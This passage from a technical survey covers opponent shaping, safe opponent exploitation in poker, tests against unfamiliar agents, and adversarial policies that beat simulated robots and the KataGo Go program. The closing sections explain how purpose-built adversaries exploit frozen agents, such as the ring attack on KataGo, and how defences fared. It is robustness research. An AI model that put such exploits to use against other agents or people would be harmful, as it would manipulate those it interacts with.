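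As a control, Lee and colleagues replayed each lifetime with DUOS using its final policy from the first match. The naive learner then cooperated in just 14.1% of rounds. Since the final policy alone discouraged cooperation, DUOS must have produced it by changing its policy over time.

### What each method reads at deployment

Lee and colleagues also list the information that each method in their comparison uses after training. This is a simplified version for the two-action games:

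| Method | Record of play | Opponent's policy | Opponent's payoffs | Assumed learning rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | Last match | No | No | None |
| SHAPER and COALA-PG | Every round so far | No | No | None |
| M-FOS (version that uses past play) | Last match | No | No | None |
| M-FOS (original version) | None | Yes | No | None |
| LOLA and POLA with opponent models | Last match | Estimated from actions | Yes | Naive learning |
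| Reciprocator | Practice matches | Yes | Yes | None |
| Naive learner | None | Yes | No | None |

Reciprocator is a 2024 method that rewards an agent for repaying its opponent's helpful and harmful actions. Agents trained with it played 2,048 unscored practice matches before each update.

DUOS needs much less information than LOLA or the original M-FOS, but no less than SHAPER or COALA-PG, which don't receive the agent's own payoff table. Its advantage over those two is that its update rule is separate from the policy and can be reused in another game. Lee and colleagues tested this by applying the rule trained on the prisoner's dilemma to Chicken and Stag Hunt without retraining it.

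### How strong the tournament results are

The methods played each other in five games. Lee and colleagues rescaled the scores in each game so that the best entrant got 1 and the worst got 0. Four methods entered all five games:

| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Coin Game | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.000 | 0.841 | 0.829 | 0.727 | 0.680 | 0.815 |
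| SHAPER | 0.631 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.902 | 1.000 | 0.713 |
| M-FOS | 0.583 | 0.646 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.844 | 0.614 |
| Naive learner | 0.150 | 0.000 | 0.868 | 0.637 | 0.302 | 0.391 |

DUOS has the highest mean, but SHAPER did better in three of the five games. Without Chicken, SHAPER would lead by 0.88 to 0.81. The rescaling also exaggerates DUOS's lead in Chicken. DUOS beat SHAPER there by 1.52 to 1.35, and the best and worst entrants were only 0.22 points per round apart.

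The entrants' training differed as well. SHAPER and M-FOS trained only against naive learners, which Lee and colleagues suggest is why they mostly learned to exploit. In Chicken they drove straight at everyone and often crashed. DUOS had also trained with copies of itself, and cooperated with them in 93.4% of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In those training games, each copy was credited with the average of their two rewards, which itself favours cooperation. A version of M-FOS that trained partly against other M-FOS agents scored slightly higher than DUOS when each method played itself. The tournament therefore compares whole training procedures and cannot isolate the benefit of learning an update rule.

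Several baselines were also missing or incomplete. Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce each method's published results before including it, which is more careful than most comparisons in this field. They excluded Advantage Alignment after all six of their attempts failed, and LOQA after only one of six succeeded. COALA-PG has no released code, so they wrote their own version, which learned to exploit naive learners but not to cooperate in a mixed group. They compared it with other methods only in the prisoner's dilemma, where it came last. This is weak evidence about COALA-PG as its inventors describe it, but it raises a question about how easily others can obtain the cooperative result.

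In the Coin Game, DUOS did not shape its opponents. There are too many states to adjust one by one, so the rule multiplies an ordinary learning step by a number between −1 and 1. It has one number for each of nine situations, defined by which coin each player last collected. After training, these numbers were always close to 1, which left the ordinary step almost unchanged. DUOS came third of five, behind SHAPER and M-FOS. Lee and colleagues think this form of rule is too restrictive for shaping.

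### Training against purpose-built exploiters

A rule that earns a lot from familiar opponents may still be easily exploited by an opponent designed to beat it. Lee and colleagues therefore added six more rounds of training, similar to PSRO. In each round they froze the rule, trained a new "exploiter" network to earn as much as possible against it, and then resumed training the rule with the exploiters added to its opponents. An exploiter chooses its policy after seeing DUOS's current one, an advantage few real opponents would have.

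To measure the effect of this training, they trained a fresh exploiter against each version of the rule. In matching pennies, exploitability fell from 0.376 to 0.144 per round, and it fell in all ten runs. After the training, DUOS beat all six of its opponents in that game, up from three. In the prisoner's dilemma, exploitability fell only from 0.106 to 0.078, a difference that could be due to chance.

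The improved rule was still exploitable, by at least 0.144. The equilibrium policy would not be exploitable, but it would also lose any chance to take advantage of weaker opponents.

Results from Chicken show a similar tension between earning more and being hard to exploit. A rule trained on Chicken earned more in the tournament than the rule from the prisoner's dilemma (2.11 versus 1.81 per round in a field without SHAPER). But it gave way to opponents that drove straight, and its exploitability was 0.885, compared with 0.020 for the rule from the prisoner's dilemma.

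### Cooperation and exploitation

The same shaping method can help or harm an opponent, depending largely on the shaper's own payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, ShapeLLM drove its opponent's reward down to 0.10. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed only the shaper's payoffs, so that it earned most from mutual cooperation, the opponent's reward rose to 2.86. Like Khan and colleagues, they warn that agents could use shaping to manipulate others, but note that it often leads to better joint outcomes than naive learning.

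Exploitation can even leave the victim better off. Meulemans and colleagues tested COALA-PG in a game where two agents pick apples that grow only if someone cleans a polluted river. The COALA-PG agents got naive learners to do most of the cleaning, yet those learners earned more reward than they did alongside agents trained by other methods.

The opponent's learning rule also limits how much a shaper can win. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, M-FOS won 0.47 per round from the naive learner in matching pennies, where the equilibrium value is 0. An opponent using exponential weights after every round would have limited M-FOS's average winnings to about 0.1 per round over the same 1,000 rounds.

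### What shaping still requires

Agents in all these experiments could see what their opponents did, either directly or from their positions on a grid. Games with hidden information are harder, because what an opponent learns from an action depends on what it already believes. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) addresses this in games where each player has a secret role. Suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to be an ally or a spy. If allies choose a certain action 80% of the time and spies 20%, then seeing that action once raises the observer's probability for "ally" to 80%, and seeing it twice, to 94%. The method calculates such changes several steps ahead and favours actions that lead to beliefs benefiting the agent.

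This calculation replaces the opponent's learning rule with an assumption about how the opponent reasons. Sane and colleagues model observers as updating by Bayes' rule, and all their agents share one network that specifies how each role behaves, so an agent can work out how others will interpret its actions. An observer that doesn't share this network might expect allies and spies to behave quite differently from what it specifies.

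Shaping methods also need opponents to train against. DUOS trained on about a million simulated lifetimes per rule in the two-action games, not counting the training of the exploiters. The program could restart each opponent at will, which is impossible with a real competitor. It also used both agents' policies to calculate the exact rewards that the rule learned from.

In the two-action games in the M-FOS and DUOS experiments, the opponent was a naive learner that computed its update from the shaper's exact policy. A real learner would have to estimate that update from the games it had played, so its responses would be noisier and perhaps slower. SHAPER, COALA-PG and ShapeLLM were tested against learners of this more realistic kind.

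Most of the games had two players with two actions each, and even the larger ones took place on small grids. The designers chose a short list of opponents, which usually consisted mostly of naive learners. DUOS coped with a naive learner that took larger steps than any in its training, but that learner still followed a rule familiar from training.

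## Limiting losses when the model of the opponent is wrong

A policy that exploits one opponent can lose heavily to another. Nashed and Zilberstein (2022) note in *A Survey on Opponent Modeling in Adversarial Domains* that researchers across the field expect better predictions to produce better play, but many studies never measure whether they do. They also warn that an agent's method of exploiting an opponent may itself be exploitable.

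Suppose an agent's model of its rock-paper-scissors opponent is the policy from the earlier exploitability example, which plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper gains 1/4 per round on average if the model is right, but loses every round if the opponent always plays scissors. A more cautious agent can play paper with probability w and otherwise choose uniformly at random. On average, it gains w/4 per round if the model is right and loses w per round at worst. With w = 0.1, the agent risks losing 0.1 per round for a possible gain of only 0.025.

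The agent can gain twice as much for the same risk by starting from the uniform policy and moving a probability of 0.1 from scissors to paper. It then gains 0.05 when the model is right and loses at most 0.1 per round to any opponent. *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) introduced the term ε-safe for strategies like this, whose expected payoff is never more than ε below a safe value. In a two-player zero-sum game, the safe value is the equilibrium value v. Searching directly for the best ε-safe strategy is too slow in all but very small games.

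### Restricted Nash response

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) finds such strategies by solving a modified game in which the opponent has to follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play however it likes. The agent does not know which is the case. Its equilibrium policy in this game is called a restricted Nash response. This policy is an ordinary equilibrium policy when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1.

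In the rock-paper-scissors example, the response changes abruptly as p rises:

| Value of p | Agent's policy | Gain if the model is right | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Uniformly random | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 1/4 | 1 |

Johanson and colleagues proved that if a restricted Nash response has exploitability ε, no other ε-safe policy earns more against the model. The free part of the opponent plays a best response to the restricted Nash response, which therefore earns v − ε against it. Any other ε-safe policy earns at least v − ε against that free part. If such a policy also earned more against the model, it would do better in the modified game, and the restricted Nash response would not be an equilibrium policy. However, the designer cannot set ε directly and has to try different values of p.

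The main experiments used two-player limit Texas Hold'em, with similar hands grouped to make the game small enough to solve. Johanson and colleagues modeled seven poker programs and computed two strategies against each: a best response, and a restricted Nash response with an exploitability of about 100 millibets per hand. (A millibet is a thousandth of a small bet, and a player that always folds loses 750 per hand.) The table shows winnings in millibets per hand for four of the seven programs. "Others" is the average against the other six programs and a near-equilibrium program.

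| Target | Best response: target | Best response: others | Restricted response: target | Restricted response: others | Near-equilibrium: target | Near-equilibrium: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 | 93 | 51 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 | 41 | 58 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 | 36 | 59 |
| S1399 | 118 | −30 | 112 | 50 | 68 | 54 |

The restricted responses gave up most of the best responses' winnings against the two weakest programs, A60 and A80, but avoided their heavy losses to other programs. In all four cases, they still did worse than the near-equilibrium program against opponents other than their target. A restricted response therefore makes sense only if the agent has some reason to expect that it will face the targeted opponent.

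Building the models also took a lot of privileged information. Johanson and colleagues typically recorded each program playing 5 million hands against an opponent that called and raised at random, and the records included the program's private cards.

### Data-biased response

*Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009), by the same group, examines restricted responses built from less data. The group modelled an overly aggressive program called Orange, which a perfect response in their simplified game could beat by 28 millibets per game. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the restricted response both easier to exploit and less successful against Orange. Even a million games were of no use if Orange had played them against itself, because self-play never reached many of the situations that came up against the agent, and the model filled these gaps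 by assuming that Orange would always call.

A single value of p treats the whole model as equally reliable. A data-biased response instead sets a confidence c(I) for each situation I in which the opponent has to act. In the modified game, the opponent chooses action a with probability

c(I) m(a | I) + (1 − c(I)) f(a | I),

where m is the model and f is the opponent's free choice. One rule for the confidence is

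c(I) = n / (s + n),

where n is the number of times the agent has seen the opponent act in that situation and s is a constant. If s = 1, the confidence is 0 with no observations, 0.5 after one and 0.9 after nine. The agent therefore prepares for the worst wherever it has no data.

Johanson and Bowling proved that this rule gives the best worst-case expected payoff over a range of prior beliefs. The range includes every belief about each situation that carries no more weight than s observations.

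Against Orange, data-biased responses were useful with any amount of data, although with 100 or 1,000 games they improved only slightly on equilibrium play. They also worked with records of self-play. Johanson and Bowling's data still included both players' cards in every game.

Counting observations protects an agent from relying on too little data, but not from misleading data. An opponent that behaves one way 999 times to set a trap raises the confidence to 0.999. Some models stay wrong no matter how much the agent observes. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* gives an example in which a widely used method considers only three possible strategies for a rock-paper-scissors opponent. The opponent plays uniformly at random, but the method becomes certain that it plays rock 20% of the time and the other moves 40% each. The best response to that model is always scissors,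 which would lose every round if the opponent switched to always playing rock.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, protect the total over a whole match. Their agent keeps an allowance k, which starts at 0, and repeats two steps:

1. It plays the policy π that does best against its model, among those that lose at most k to any opponent.
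2. After seeing the opponent's move b, it adds U(π, b) − v to k, where U(π, b) is the average payoff of π against b.

The agent never risks more than k, so k never falls below 0. Because k is also the agent's expected total earnings minus v for each round played, that expected total is at least Tv after T rounds. This guarantee holds however the opponent adapts.

The amount an agent may risk must depend on expected payoffs rather than actual winnings, because a lucky win is not a mistake by the opponent. An agent that risked its lucky winnings would lose on average to a strong opponent whenever it was ahead, and equilibrium play would not recover these losses when it was behind.

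In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, this method never exploits the opponent. The uniform policy averages 0 against every move, so the allowance stays at 0 even if the opponent always plays rock. Suppose the opponent has a fourth move, a blunder that gives the agent 0.5 whatever the agent plays. After one blunder, the allowance is large enough for the agent to play the 0.1-safe policy for at least five rounds. If the model turns out to be wrong, the agent returns to uniform play with its expected total still at or above 0.

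This guarantee requires more knowledge of the game than of the opponent. The agent has to know the equilibrium value and be able to calculate the worst loss of every policy it considers. In poker, the agent often doesn't see the cards of an opponent that folds, so to stay safe it can count only the gain from the smallest mistake the opponent could have made, given what the agent saw. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) reports that algorithms of this kind have succeeded in small games, where the equilibrium is typically known in advance. Programs for no-limit Texas Hold'em compute equilibria of simplified versions of the game, so their strategies are somewhat exploitable even before they adapt to an opponent. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) therefore requires only that adapting not make such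 programs more exploitable than they were before.

### Checking a strategy before playing it

A recent method measures the worst loss of each strategy just before the agent uses it. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, call it CS-RNR. At set points during a match, the agent does the following:

1. It groups similar decisions and compares how often the opponent has taken each action with how often an equilibrium player would.
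2. It treats a difference as real only if the whole confidence interval lies more than 0.1 from the equilibrium frequency, and assumes the smallest difference that the interval allows.
3. It computes a data-biased response to the resulting model.
4. It calculates how much a best-responding opponent would win from this response. If the answer exceeds a fixed budget, the agent tries a lower confidence in the model.

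The last step does not use the model, so a wrong model can reduce the agent's winnings but cannot raise its expected loss above the budget, apart from a small numerical error. This holds even if the opponent knows the agent's strategy. But the budget applies to each hand, whereas Ganzfried and Sandholm's guarantee covers the whole match. With a budget of 0.15 chips per hand, the agent's expected loss over 800 hands could reach 120 chips.

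Li and Huang tested CS-RNR in 800-hand matches against 24 scripted opponents in Leduc hold'em, a very small form of poker. The gains below are measured in chips per hand above the equilibrium value, over the last fifth of each match.

| Method | Average gain | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| CS-RNR, with a budget of 0.15 | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Data-biased response with a fixed confidence of 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
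| Best response to the model half the time, equilibrium otherwise | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Best response to the opponent's true policy | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The fixed data-biased response did almost as well as CS-RNR and also stayed under 0.15, though its design did not guarantee this. At a fixed confidence of 0.7, it exceeded that limit on a smaller set of opponents. The main benefit of CS-RNR is thus the check, which mattered most against an opponent that played badly until the agent began to exploit it, then switched to a best response. Against this opponent, CS-RNR lost 0.009 chips per hand, while the same system without a budget lost 1.25.

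CS-RNR is slow to detect small weaknesses. It needs around 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%, and 800 hands provide only tens of observations for each group of decisions. In a test against 12 opponents with many small weaknesses and no large one, the agent began to exploit one opponent within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000. If an opponent changed its habits before CS-RNR detected them, the method would find little to exploit. CS-RNR also has to search the full game tree, which is practical in Leduc but not in large games.

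Some recent work does not guarantee a limit on losses. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) describes a poker agent that remembers earlier hands and was trained against a varied pool of exploitable opponents. It learned to exploit weak opponents both like and unlike those in the pool, and did no worse against equilibrium players. This last result is not evidence that the agent is safe from exploitation, because an equilibrium player doesn't try to exploit anyone. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, even an agent that always plays paper breaks even against an equilibrium player.

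### Training against an ensemble

When a game is too large or complicated to solve, designers can train an agent against several opponents that are themselves learning to beat it. With K opponents, the agent maximises its average return

(1/K) Σₖ U(π, πₖ),

where πₖ is the policy of opponent k. This requires only a simulator.

*Robust Opponent Modeling via Adversarial Ensemble Reinforcement Learning in Asymmetric Imperfect-Information Games* (Shen and How, 2019) tested the idea in a game where an officer must decide whether a disguised stranger is an ally or an enemy. The officer gets a reward of 10 for catching an enemy and −20 for catching an ally. An enemy can run straight home, or first head towards the allies' base to mislead the officer. The ensemble had four opponents with discount factors from 0.9 to 0.9995, so some were more short-sighted than others. The full method also added and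 removed opponents during training to keep the ensemble small but effective.

To measure robustness, Shen and How froze each trained officer and trained a new opponent against it:

| How the officer trained | Reward in training | Reward against the new opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Against a single opponent | −11.8 | −16.5 |
| Against an ensemble, without optimising its membership | −15.0 | −15.6 |
| Against an ensemble, with optimised membership | −13.2 | −14.4 |

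The officer with a single opponent did best in training and worst afterwards, which suggests it overfitted. But the differences are modest, and each new opponent used the same learning algorithm as the old ones.

A high average also does not rule out a large loss to one opponent. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors ensemble consists of three opponents, which always play rock, paper and scissors respectively. Every policy that ignores history averages 0 against this ensemble, so training does not favor the uniform policy over always playing paper. Training penalizes such weaknesses only if the opponents keep adapting to the agent, as the exploiters did in DUOS's later training.

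### More than two players

In a two-player zero-sum game, the agent gains whatever its opponent loses, but with three players that gain may go to the other opponent. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) examines how this affects poker programs that prepare a strategy for the whole game and then refine it during play. With two players, well-designed refinements cannot make the program more exploitable. No such guarantee existed for games with more players, and Pluribus, which plays six-player poker at a superhuman level, refines its strategy without one.

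A refinement can increase the largest gain that any one player could make by changing strategy. Li and Huang derived a limit on that increase. In three-player Leduc and another small poker game with up to six players, unchecked refinements raised this gain beyond a small tolerance in 12% to 100% of cases. A program that calculated the limit and rejected any refinement that might exceed the tolerance never made a harmful change. It still accepted 86% of standard refinements in Leduc and 41% in the other game.

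This result does not guarantee the agent a minimum payoff. An opponent that cannot gain by changing strategy may still be able to hurt the agent by doing so, and two opponents could change strategies together.

### When the guaranteed floor is too low

In games that are not zero-sum, an agent can still calculate the highest payoff it can guarantee itself, but this may be far below what it could earn. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting guarantees at least 1 per round. Cooperating with probability c lowers the guarantee to 1 − c, so a completely safe agent always defects. Over 100 rounds, two such agents earn 100 each, while each would earn 300 if both cooperated.

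Ganzfried and Sandholm's allowance doesn't solve this. If the opponent cooperates while the agent defects, the agent earns 4 more than the floor, which adds to its allowance and lets it cooperate for a few rounds. But two agents that start with an allowance of 0 will both defect, so neither ever gains any allowance.

*Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) proposes starting with a small positive allowance, called risk capital. If the allowance is 1 for the whole match, the agent can cooperate in the first round. If the opponent always defects, the agent then stops cooperating and finishes with 99 instead of 100. Against tit-for-tat, the agent earns 3 in the first round, which raises its allowance to 3, and it can continue cooperating for a total of 300, gaining 200 after risking 1.

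Much smaller amounts can also grow. If two agents each cooperate with probability 0.01, each risks 0.01 and earns about 0.03 above the floor on average. Roman and colleagues argue that reinvesting such returns makes them grow exponentially. However, under the accounting rule above, an agent that stakes its whole allowance of 0.01 loses all of it if the opponent defects, which has a 99% chance of happening in the first round.

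The allowance limits how much an agent can lose, but the agent also needs a rule for when to stop cooperating if the opponent defects. After 50 rounds of mutual cooperation, the agent in the first example has an allowance of 101. If the opponent then defects in all 50 remaining rounds, the agent could keep cooperating and finish with 150, well above its guarantee of 99. If it stopped cooperating after the first defection, it would finish with 199.

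Another option is to guard only against opponents that pursue their own rewards. In Roman and colleagues' version of Stag Hunt, two agents earn 1 each if both hunt the stag and 1/4 each if both hunt hares. An agent that hunts the stag alone earns 0, while its partner earns 3/4. Hunting hares guarantees 1/4, but a partner that leaves the agent to hunt the stag alone earns 3/4 instead of 1, so this worst case may be unlikely. This reasoning requires the agent to know its partner's payoffs, as LOLA also does. Even then, a self-interested partner may hunt hares because it expects the agent to do so.

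*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* compares outcomes with what would have happened by default, rather than with the worst case. It considers people who let representatives play a game for them, and looks for instructions that leave everyone at least as well off as if the representatives had played the original game. Suppose two firms use bargaining programs, and a failed negotiation leads to a lawsuit that costs each firm 10. The firms could agree to settle failures by arbitration, which costs each of them 2, and tell both programs to treat arbitration as if it cost 10. If the programs then bargain exactly as before, neither firm can end up worse off, and each saves 8 whenever negotiations fail. Neither firm needs to predict how the programs will bargain, but each has to trust that the other gave its program the agreed instructions.

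## Testing agents against opponents they were not trained with

Methods that calculate an agent's worst loss work only in small games, so designers of agents for larger ones have to rely on tests. A test supports a claim of robustness only for the conditions it varies. Four of these matter most for agents that meet unfamiliar opponents:

- who the opponents are, and whether the agent trained with them or with others like them;
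- whether they adapt, either during an episode or by retraining between episodes;
- what the agent may read about them, in training and in the test;
- whether they gain by hiding what they know or by misleading the agent.

A method can do well under one realistic condition and remain untested under another. LIAM needs only the agent's own observations and actions at deployment, but it was tested against the same ten opponents it was trained with. MBOM was tested against opponents that kept learning, but it had access to the full state and the opponents' actions.

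### Separately trained partners and strangers

Agents that train together can settle on conventions that other agents don't share, as the blind agents in the Prediction Game did. Zero-shot coordination tests for this by pairing agents from separate training runs, with no chance to practise together. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues, who proposed the test in 2020, illustrated it with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, both earn its value, which is 1 for nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they earn nothing.

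Two agents that train together can easily settle on one of the nine levers worth 1 and earn that reward every time. An agent from another run will probably have settled on a different one. If each run picks among the nine at random, agents from different runs match one time in nine and average 0.11. Choosing the lever worth 0.9 is better, because it is the only one that agents can single out without having trained together.

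Lee and colleagues ran a similar check on DUOS in the prisoner's dilemma. Agents from different training runs learned to cooperate much as identical copies did, so their cooperation did not depend on a convention specific to one run. But all the runs used the same training procedure, as is usual in tests of zero-shot coordination. A good result suggests that agents from two companies could cooperate if both companies used the same published method, but it provides little evidence about a company that uses a different one.

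In ad hoc teamwork, an agent joins teammates that it did not train with and that may use quite different methods, as when a new robot joins a warehouse full of another manufacturer's machines. In 2010, Peter Stone and colleagues proposed a way to compare two such agents. The tester draws a task and a reasonably competent team from a pool, removes one member at random, and measures how well the team does with each candidate in the empty place. After many draws, the candidate with the higher average score is the better teammate for that pool. The result depends heavily on the pool. Also, because the team shares a goal, no teammate has a reason to mislead the newcomer.

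### Melting Pot

Melting Pot, a set of tests from Google DeepMind, extends this idea to games where interests partly conflict. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) separates each game's rules and physical environment, called the substrate, from a "background population" of other agents. Designers may train their agents on the substrate by any method and for any length of time, but without access to the background population. The test then mixes the two groups and measures the average return of the designers' agents.

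*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that the agents already know the substrate, so the test measures only how well they cope with unfamiliar individuals. To do well, agents usually need to have met similar behaviour in training. The test allows any training method, so a high score does not show that a method could work without privileged information in training.

Some researchers use Melting Pot's games without its test against unfamiliar agents. *CoDreamer* (2024) trains and evaluates agents only on the original games and replaces their individual rewards with one shared total. Its Melting Pot scores are therefore not evidence of how agents perform with strangers or when interests conflict. The setup is reasonable for a paper about cooperation within a team, and the paper describes it openly.

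### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to language-model agents. It reports on a 2024 contest in which 25 teams submitted agents for five kinds of social situation. In one, fruit merchants haggle over prices, and in another, workers decide whether to join a strike that raises wages only if enough of them take part.

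The teams developed their agents on public scenarios. The organisers then tested the agents on 14 new ones, which changed the setting, the number of players and the other agents. Some scenarios placed a few outsiders among copies of the submitted agent to test whether cooperation would continue. In others, the submitted agent was in the minority and had to adapt to the majority's conventions. The organisers also included some uncooperative groups. The best entrants later played each other.

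The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest score theoretically possible in each scenario, to 1, the highest. Only five did significantly better than a simple "rational agent" baseline. Agents had particular trouble when a scenario required persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour, each of which lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

The scores are weak evidence about current systems because every entrant had to use Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024 that sometimes failed to produce a relevant answer. The rule kept richer teams from buying an advantage, but it also limited the results to a single model. Some participants reported that their agents had scored markedly higher on the public scenarios than on the new ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have overfitted to the public scenarios, a more general risk that a contest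 without hidden scenarios would not have revealed.

The table compares what the four designs usually vary.

| Test | Unfamiliar opponents | Opponents that adapt | Limits on what the agent reads | Opponents that gain by misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot coordination | Yes, but trained by the same method | Rarely | During the test only | No |
| Ad hoc teamwork | Yes | In some studies | Varies | No |
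| Melting Pot | Yes | Within an episode at most | During the test only | In some games |
| Concordia | Yes | Within an episode | Yes, since new scenarios and characters stay hidden | In some scenarios, such as haggling |

In all four, the people who designed the other agents have never seen the agent under test. Even a merchant that bluffs in Concordia uses a general bluff, not one chosen because it works on that agent.

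### Training an adversary against a frozen agent

A harsher test fixes the agent's policy and trains a new opponent to beat it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) did this in *Adversarial Policies* with simulated robots playing sports such as football penalties and sumo wrestling. Other researchers had trained these robots by self-play against earlier versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps.

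The attacker could play against the frozen robot (the "victim") without limit and see its actions, but not its parameters. Since the victim never changed, the attacker could use PPO. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victim.

In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The ordinary blocker won 47% of games, and the adversary won 86%. The adversary stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. A blocker that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of games, so the adversary's posture harmed this runner in a way that other unusual behavior did not.

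Gleave and colleagues then stopped the runner from seeing its opponent's position. The runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, losing 78% of games, but won 99% of games against the adversary. More information about an opponent can therefore hurt an agent if the opponent controls that information and the agent has learned to react badly to it.

The attack did not work against every victim in sumo, where falling over loses the match. The adversary knelt in the centre of the ring, and one victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of matches, less often than ordinary opponents did.

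Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. A second adversary, trained against the improved runner, won at least as often as the first had before that training. It won by lying down and tripping the runner, which required physical contact.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

These robots were not especially good at their sports, so their weaknesses might have reflected a general lack of skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) chose a much stronger victim, the open-source Go program KataGo. KataGo learned mainly by playing itself, and before each move it searches through possible continuations, with the amount of search measured in "visits". At 4,096 visits per move, it was already well above the best humans.

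The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters, which they call gray-box access. When searching for a move, their adversary used this access to predict KataGo's replies. It trained against progressively stronger versions of KataGo, because early on it would have learned little from losing every game to the strongest one.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending games too early and won 99.9% of the time when KataGo did not search. Training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented the mistake, and the adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games. Testing only that adversary would have missed a remaining weakness. When they trained a new adversary against the corrected program, it won all 1,048 games when KataGo did not search and 95.7% when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. It also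 won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits.

The new adversary places a small group of stones for KataGo to surround. It then surrounds and captures the ring that KataGo has formed, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it wins by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo, not by being a better player overall. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

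More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer.

The attack also worked without access to the target program. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player this weak would ordinarily lose every game. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, he then won over 90% of his games against a KataGo program run by someone else. Keeping an agent's parameters secret is therefore weak protection if similar agents are public.

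### Attempts to defend Go programs

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already in progress. By May 2023, the original adversary had stopped winning, with no wins in 50 games against a version using 32 visits. After further training against the new versions, the adversary won 47% of games against KataGo using 4,096 visits.

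Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new adversaries against each finished program.

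| Defence | New attack | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special training positions (December 2023 version) | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Special training positions (December 2023 version) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Special training positions (May 2024 version) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the final round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
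| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from an adversary outside the rounds | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly let the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from taking a stone back. The other attacks varied details of the ring, such as its size or the stones inside it, and a human defender would find these variations no harder to deal with.

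The nine rounds helped the final program beat all the earlier adversaries, and the adversary from outside the rounds won only 4% of games once the program used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, but that none of the defences generalised to new attacks. The transformer also failed, which suggests that the convolutional network did not cause the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program plays only an opponent that chooses moves exactly as it does and may never explore the positions that both misjudge.

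*ResTNet* (2024) reports a more encouraging result for a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. The known ring adversary's average success rate against it was 23.91%, down from 70.44%. A later version of the paper, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024), also reports stronger ordinary play, with the win rate in full-size Go rising from 53.6% to 60.9%. But an existing adversary is the easiest kind to resist. Training KataGo on special positions reduced an existing adversary's wins to almost nothing, yet the program still lost to new adversaries.

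KataGo moved to transformers in 2026. *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that the new networks play significantly better and misread fewer fights. Nobody appears to have published a test that trains a new adversary against them. Their greater strength is poor evidence of robustness, since KataGo was already superhuman when the first attacks beat it.

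### Cost and incomplete coverage

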